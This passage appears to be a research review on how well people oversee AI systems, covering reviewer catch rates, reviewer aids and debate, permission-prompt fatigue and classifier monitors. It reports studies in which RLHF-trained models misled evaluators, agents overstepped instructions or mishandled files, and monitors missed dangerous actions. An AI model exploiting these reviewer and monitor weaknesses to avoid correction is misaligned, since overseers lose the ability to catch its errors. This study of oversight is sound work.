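Reviewers also tend to notice different things. Only about 26 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. So an expert who is asked whether anything is wrong with a piece of work will probably leave out some problems that a colleague would have raised. If an agent has reason to doubt a particular step, it should ask about that step, because a general review that doesn't mention the step is weak evidence that it is sound.

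### Why an AI system gets the hard cases

Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose many slides with atypia and DCIS, which are difficult to diagnose and much rarer in practice. A follow-up analysis, reported by The ASCO Post, applied the same pathologists' error rates to the usual mix of biopsies among women aged 50 to 59. With fewer difficult slides, the pathologists would disagree with the panel about 8 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

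Even in the ordinary mix of cases, a diagnosis of atypia is unreliable. When a pathologist reports atypia, the panel would confirm it about 38 percent of the time, give a milder diagnosis 54 percent of the time, and give a more severe one 9 percent of the time.

Suppose a hospital whose pathologists are right 92 percent of the time installs an AI system that reads biopsies, settles the clear ones itself and sends the rest to a pathologist. The hospital should expect the pathologists to be right less often on the slides they receive, because the easy slides that produce the 92 percent no longer reach them. If the system sends slides that the panel would call atypia, the pathologists' answers will match the panel's 48 percent of the time. If it sends slides on which pathologists would want a second opinion, the figure is 63 percent. To know how accurate the answers are, the hospital has to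 measure accuracy on the slides the system sends.

The pattern recurs elsewhere, though the hard category varies. In *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, a study of 21 pathologists, participants agreed with expert diagnoses 91 percent of the time on invasive cancer, 39 percent on atypia and 35 percent on DCIS. Senior pathologists did better overall than trainees, at 70 percent against 55 percent.

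Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians rating HealthBench answers agreed about the clearly good and clearly bad ones and split on those in between. This is partly true by definition, because they measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, so physicians necessarily disagreed about any answer that only half of them passed. When they recalculated the quality score for each judgement with that judgement left out, the pattern remained but explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

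All this assumes that the same cases are hard for both people and the AI system. That is true when the evidence itself is ambiguous, as it is on many atypia slides. But when the system is unsure because it lacks a fact that the expert has, such as a patient's history, the expert can be right nearly every time.

A system can't easily tell in advance which cases experts will disagree about. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict from features of the HealthBench text which cases would divide physicians. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their best model picked out the disputed one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They cite an earlier project on eye scans that reached 78 percent, so prediction may work better for standardized images than for open-ended advice.

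### When the model is as good as the expert

Setting aside a few ambiguous questions, Astra's answers differed from the physicists' original solutions on several problems in TheoPhysEval, and the physicists were right on only one of them. People usually trust the expert's answer when a model disagrees, but doing so here would have corrected one error and introduced several.

The problem that Astra and every other model failed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues point out that the person who set the problem had information the models lacked. The human answer was valuable because calculation would not reliably recover that information, which the setter knew much as a user knows which branches they meant.

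These are well-defined calculations, and models don't lead so clearly on every kind of expert work. In the study of reviews, 60 percent of the criticisms by GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, were correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But only 86 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer. Kim and colleagues had limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which they describe as a stricter standard. The limit may also have helped the AI reviewers, since a reviewer who can make only five criticisms will leave out the trivial ones that lower a human reviewer's average.

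A second AI model is a poor replacement for a second expert, even if it is as accurate. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different AI reviewers, 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 percent for human reviewers. So an expert who is no more accurate than the model can still find problems that another model would miss.

As models improve, their agreement with experts becomes a less useful measure of their accuracy. If experts are right 87 percent of the time, a perfect model will appear to be wrong on the other 13 percent. Someone has to review the disagreements to find out whether the model or the expert was right.

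Researchers found the mistakes in the TheoPhysEval solutions by asking the physicists to re-examine solutions that conflicted with the model's, rather than to produce new ones. An AI system could do the same by showing an expert exactly where their answers differ. This takes an expert's time, and GDPval graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task. The expert must also recognize the better answer when shown both, which is easier for a calculation than for a slide that the same pathologist may read differently a month later.

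## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

In recent experiments, reviewers caught about 40 to 55 percent of the mistakes that weren't obvious, and they were often just as confident when they missed one. An expert who sees that their answer differs from an AI system's knows that at least one of them is wrong, but an overseer reviewing finished work usually gets no such warning. Giving reviewers help sometimes improves their results, and it works best when they can check what the AI system says against something else, such as a document or their own knowledge.

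### How researchers measure catches

In the standard study design, reviewers judge a set of AI outputs that contains either planted errors or real mistakes listed in a separate answer key. Researchers measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and usually ask reviewers how confident they are.

Experiments differ in what they count as a catch. Some only require a reviewer to call the output wrong or express doubt on a scale, while others require the reviewer to fix the mistake, which is harder. Their catch rates are therefore only roughly comparable.

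Without planted errors or an answer key, researchers can count only the mistakes that somebody caught. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents and the researchers tracked every correction. The person caught an error that another team member had introduced in 18, 8 and 18 percent of the corrections, and the lead agent did so in 18, 25 and 22 percent. These are shares of the corrections, so they don't measure what fraction of all errors the person or the lead agent caught.

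### Checking the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, its code had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. On the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

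Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. They readily noticed the visible defects, which was almost unavoidable because they couldn't hand in a task until its checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people tried to fix code that was already right, so the experiment's false alarm rate is unknown.

Most of the misses came from people who did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. So in about half of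 all cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

One task shows how easily this happens. The agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the total should be zero.

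Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often in both halves, but in the second their checks were more likely to expose the defect, and they were better at recognizing it. Between the halves, they had seen the results for their first three tasks. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Most overseers don't get that kind of feedback, so the 28 percent figure may be closer to what happens in ordinary work.

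A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more alert. When a silent defect came straight after a visible one, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

People who review an agent's research also tend to check the wrong thing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code while the user watches. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent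 couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary. They caught 39 percent of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when it was a text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers in each set, so the tasks may explain the difference equally well.

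Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In outline, it often was, but an agent can choose the right websites in the right order and still misread a price on one of them. A flowchart shows the order of the steps but may not show the misreading.

Programmers also struggle to judge much smaller pieces of work. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at that point in the program. The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct and 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Explanations in plain English did not help overall.

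### Large mistakes and small ones

An overall catch rate depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers included. In the coding experiment, participants fixed the refund defect 75 percent of the time. Another defect, which merged two gym classes if one began exactly when the other ended, was fixed only 8 percent of the time. The catch rate also varied with participants' skill. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

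*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) directly measured how the size of an error affects how often people catch it. The paper's AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's reasons and scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some scores had been changed.

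The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch. They raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off. A four-point error gives the best possible score to something that deserves the worst, or the reverse.

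These errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones, because Dong and colleagues kept only those that an expert could verify from the video itself. But the "right" scores are debatable, because a single researcher settled them after reading both the experts' ratings and EduPanel's comments, and the experts' scores agreed only moderately with each other.

| Source | Who reviewed what | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
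|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people; code with silent defects | 39% (defects fixed) | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers; assertions | 49% | 26% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts; scores for teaching videos | 44% | 10% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 employees; answers from a web agent | 54% (calculated) | 8% with the old interface; 0% with the new (calculated) |

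All of these catch rates are well above the 13.6 percent of testers who blocked a dangerous command in Anthropic's permission-prompt study.

### Confidence and accuracy

Reviewers' confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether they are right, so asking how sure they are may not help an AI system tell when they are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 percent of the silent defects they failed to fix. Their average confidence was 4.08 on the task where one person in 12 fixed the defect and 4.50 on the task where nine did. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about equally confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions, although they did much worse on the incorrect ones.

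People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide. In the coding experiment, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks with each other, since someone who gave high ratings throughout had not necessarily checked more than anyone else. An agent might learn more from asking "what did you check?" than "are you sure?", although these experiments did not test that.

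A better display can increase misplaced confidence. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked all of these to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the standard one, a difference that could easily be chance.

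The published averages imply that that small difference came from how participants judged right answers. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface. That increase is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the estimated effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a row of green check marks, some of them mistaken, may have reassured people.

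### Does training on human approval make mistakes harder to catch?

Reviewers' weaknesses would matter more if AI systems learned to exploit them. Training on people's judgements rewards a model for answers that look right, even when they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

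Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the question-answering experiment and from 47 to 70 percent in another. The share of faulty programs they approved rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

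*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the danger of training models on human approval, but its evidence is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for a model to earn rewards without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

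The criticism is about how Wen and colleagues trained the models, so their figures still show that evaluators in a hurry approved most of the wrong answers these models gave. Whether ordinary training would produce such models remains unproven.

### Does help for the reviewer work?

Researchers have tried to help reviewers with critiques, summaries, sources and arguments for both sides. In 2024, OpenAI found that code critiques written by its model CriticGPT help people catch bugs. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

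A court task provides some of the best evidence that helping human reviewers can work. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), law students checked past cases against the requirements. In a random sample of 92 cases, they found six that the court should have rejected outright but had not.

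Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and quotes supporting passages from the filings. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took about a quarter less time. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, and students without it caught 11.

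Other experiments found no such benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right 75 percent of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a language model and could change their answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent after it, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong.

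Participants in the second study had more time. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also got a list, written by the model, of points to look into. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. For example, a participant who verifies three true statements in an answer may come to trust a fourth that is false.

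A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI help and were right 73 percent of the time. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than anyone in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI system's answers made anyone less accurate, but the result gives no sign that the answers helped.

### What the comparison is with

These results conflict less than they seem to. The law students with an assistant did better than those without one. Recchia and colleagues' participants also did better with a model than without one, but not as well as the model alone. The comparison with unassisted people is the right one for deciding how to support a court clerk who will review the case anyway. When an AI system is deciding whether to ask a human at all, the comparison with the model alone matters more.

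A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues used the stricter comparison. It combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and, as Recchia and colleagues summarize it, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to improve when creating content. The team usually beat both when the person was better than the AI system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no average loss.

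A short calculation shows why a fairly good reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system answers two-option questions and is right with probability q. A reviewer with catch rate c and false alarm rate f switches to the other option whenever they reject an answer. The final answer is then right with probability

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c

This is higher than q only if

c / f > q / (1 − q)

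If a system is right 75 percent of the time, a reviewer has to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones to improve on its accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38 percent) where the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they went wrong on about 18 percent of the questions the model got right. That ratio is only about two to one, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed.

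The ratio of catch rate to false alarm rate that a reviewer needs in order to improve accuracy climbs quickly as systems improve, reaching 19 to one for a system that is right 95 percent of the time. With the EduPanel experts' catch rate of 44 percent and false alarm rate of 10 percent, a reviewer would improve only a system that is right less than about 81 percent of the time. The calculation treats rejecting a correct answer and missing a mistake as equally bad, although missing a mistake is worse when the action is an irreversible deletion. It still shows why helping reviewers catch slightly more mistakes may achieve nothing if it also raises their false alarm rate.

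### Debate

Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the person can judge an argument they couldn't have produced.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims instead, accuracy didn't improve (51 percent before and 49 percent after). In another version, a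 group vote that gave some judges more weight than others raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too few for a result of 58 percent to be clearly better than chance. The debates mostly removed the disadvantage that some judges started with. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, a more encouraging result for anyone who hopes to rely on a reviewer's confidence.

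Earlier results depended on who had seen the evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues report that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in that setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. But Recchia and colleagues report that stronger advisers made Khan and colleagues' judges less accurate when there was a single adviser, equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and no opponent to respond.

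Carro and colleagues note that when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A debater who has read a hidden text can give the judge new facts, and the opponent can challenge any that are false. Debate adds less when everyone has the same information. Models trained to win debates have also learned to exploit their judges' weaknesses, at least when the judge is another AI model.

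### What the reviewer can check

In the successful cases, the reviewer could test the AI system's claims without having to trust it, often by using knowledge the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. In the reanalysis, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works well as long as people have knowledge the model lacks, but it requires no skill at detecting the model's mistakes, and its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

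A whole panel of reviewers can miss a mistake because they lack knowledge. One of the EduPanel videos wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, a form of cell division, when it happens earlier. All 12 experts at first accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge. EduPanel flagged the mistake.

Knowledge may also explain why some reviewers resist bad advice. The EduPanel experts and Recchia and colleagues' participants all answered before seeing the AI system's answer. The experts seldom changed their ratings, and fewer than 4 percent of the ratings moved toward a planted error and away from the right score. Recchia and colleagues' participants moved a long way toward the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The tasks differed in many ways, but the experts had watched the video and had reasons for their scores, while the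 other participants had mostly guessed.

The law students are an exception, because they didn't know more than their assistant. Working alone, they were less accurate than it on all seven requirements. With its help, they were slightly more accurate than it on six, though those differences were too small to rule out chance. They sometimes followed its wrong advice, but they caught most of its mistakes. They could check its answers against the original filing, where the relevant passage was highlighted. If the assistant gave a date for the debtor's last payment, a student could read the passage and see whether the date was right.

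Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study could use the internet, but they weren't given links from claims to their sources. They had to find out for themselves whether a sentence in Lojban meant "cry" or "scream". Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistance is most promising where a person can verify an answer faster than produce one.

Automated reviewers also depend on having the right information. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied customer service agents that sometimes made changes they should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. An AI judge that read the conversations approved at least 10 of 11 such cases, and a stronger judge approved 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was allowed with whether one had happened. The rule had an advantage, though, because it was given part of the answer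 key. When the stronger judge was given the policy document, it also caught all 11, but it marked most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly as failures.

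## Do people become less accurate when they are asked often?

People who answer many similar queries seem to catch fewer of the dangerous ones as they go on. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the share of testers who blocked a dangerous command fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts. Most of the reviewers in the previous section judged a handful of items and knew that judging them was their task, whereas a programmer using a coding agent may get hundreds of prompts a day while trying to do something else. An AI system that asks more often can therefore get worse answers, so its designers partly determine how often people err by choosing how often it asks.

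### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the test in August 2026 to explain why it was changing the way Claude Code asks for permission. Each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among routine prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because the test changed only the text of the prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

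The fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. But the later commands probably weren't harder to recognize, since the classifier's block rate didn't change with session length. Because of the decline, the overall figure of 13.6 percent also depends on how long the sessions were.

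Other features of the test could have pushed the figure either way. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. The article does not report how often they blocked harmless commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

### How much the person adds

Even a weak reviewer is useful if they catch what an automated check misses. Anthropic's counts show that the testers seldom did.

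| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 percent. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. If the commands were all separate cases, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the article doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the classifier's misses might all come from one or two that also looked harmless to people.

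Stopping every command that either the tester or the classifier blocked would raise the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If their errors had been independent, the rate would still have risen to only 90.5 percent. The testers' low catch rate therefore limits the gain more than the overlap between their errors and the classifier's does.

The classifier does worse on less obvious cases. The 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic reported in March 2026 comes from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, so the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

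In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that left the scope or risk of a task unclear, including requests to clean up branches. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 37 percent of the 253 actions in the test. But even among the actions it did check, its classifier missed 70 percent of the bad ones and blocked 32 percent of the good ones. They attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload. Their result doesn't show that people would do better on the same actions.

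People might do better when the doubt is about what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user could settle such a question in seconds. The commands in the tester study were dangerous whatever anyone had meant, so the gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence of how much people help when their own instructions are unclear.

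### When people stop reading, or turn the prompts off

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. A later version extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must again approve each action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

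Anthropic also supported the change by comparing real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

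Many users had already stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often this causes harm. But they do show that frequent prompts can lead users to turn off approval, and a catch rate leaves out the errors those users never get a chance to catch.

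Developers call the loss of attention "approval fatigue." The term covers several problems, which research on other kinds of checking helps to distinguish.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated baggage. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

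Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other items but want stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of dangerous commands and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones. Under the standard model of such judgements, a reviewer with the same ability who is more reluctant to say "dangerous" might miss 35 percent and wrongly stop only 1.5 percent. Among 1,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, the more reluctant reviewer would miss seven dangerous commands instead of two, but make about 21 errors in total instead of 100. Becoming more reluctant is reasonable if all errors are equally bad, but harmful if a miss destroys a week of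 someone's work.

The effect may be weaker for people who approve an agent's actions. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right, and approvers rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a sign that journals may have favored striking results.

Rarity alone probably doesn't explain why the testers blocked so few dangerous commands. They blocked 13.6 percent, while people in search experiments often still find 60 to 70 percent of rare targets. People in those experiments are at least looking for something, whereas many of the testers may not have been reading the prompts.

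Several remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, but planting extra targets works better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared among Ls in 10 percent of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always contained a T and revealed it afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved more for the kind the researchers planted more often.

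Airport security systems already project fictitious weapons into images of real bags. A coding tool could likewise show an occasional fake dangerous prompt, which would also measure how often the user catches them. But this would add more prompts, and users might learn to look only for the kinds of danger the tool plants.

### Too many warnings

Hospitals had this problem long before coding agents. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46 to 96 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92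 percent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

Overriding a warning can be the right decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. Doctors often explained that they had overridden a warning because the patient had already tolerated the drug. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software produces too many useless ones. Similarly, if people approve most of an agent's commands, they may be missing bad commands, or the agent may be asking about too many harmless ones.

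In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who had received over a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, to find out why people ignore alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

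If the 30 percent drop were causal and held for any number of reminders, clinicians would accept the most reminders in total when they received three per visit. Those who received six would accept about as many as those who received one. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other rather than changing how many reminders they got, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the drop. Accepting a reminder is also not always the right decision.

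### Trust, habit and tiredness

People have a reason to check an agent less when it is usually right. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. They approved 30.1 percent of the changes in the earlier part of the period and 36.8 percent in the later part. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human programmers' changes in the same projects fell.

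Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write.

Developers' accounts support the idea that habit plays a part. Those quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among all the developers surveyed, 70 percent of those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents said they did this, compared with 43 percent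 of those who didn't. Telling people about the risks may therefore not make them read the prompts.

People in the habit of approving stop too little, but tired experts may raise too many false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false alarm rate was 17 percent early in the morning and 28 percent late in the morning.

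### Limited reviewer capacity

Most systems that decide when to defer to a person assume the person is equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues built one that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when accuracy drops. This requires someone to check those answers later, which is rarely practical for permission prompts. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for fatigue using the number of cases the person has already handled. In their simulations, sharing the work this way gave better results than leaving it all to the AI system or all to the person.

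*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulated reviewer to show how asking more often can make a system less safe. An automated guard decides which of 125 actions to send to the reviewer and lets the rest proceed. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

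| Reviews before reliability falls | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

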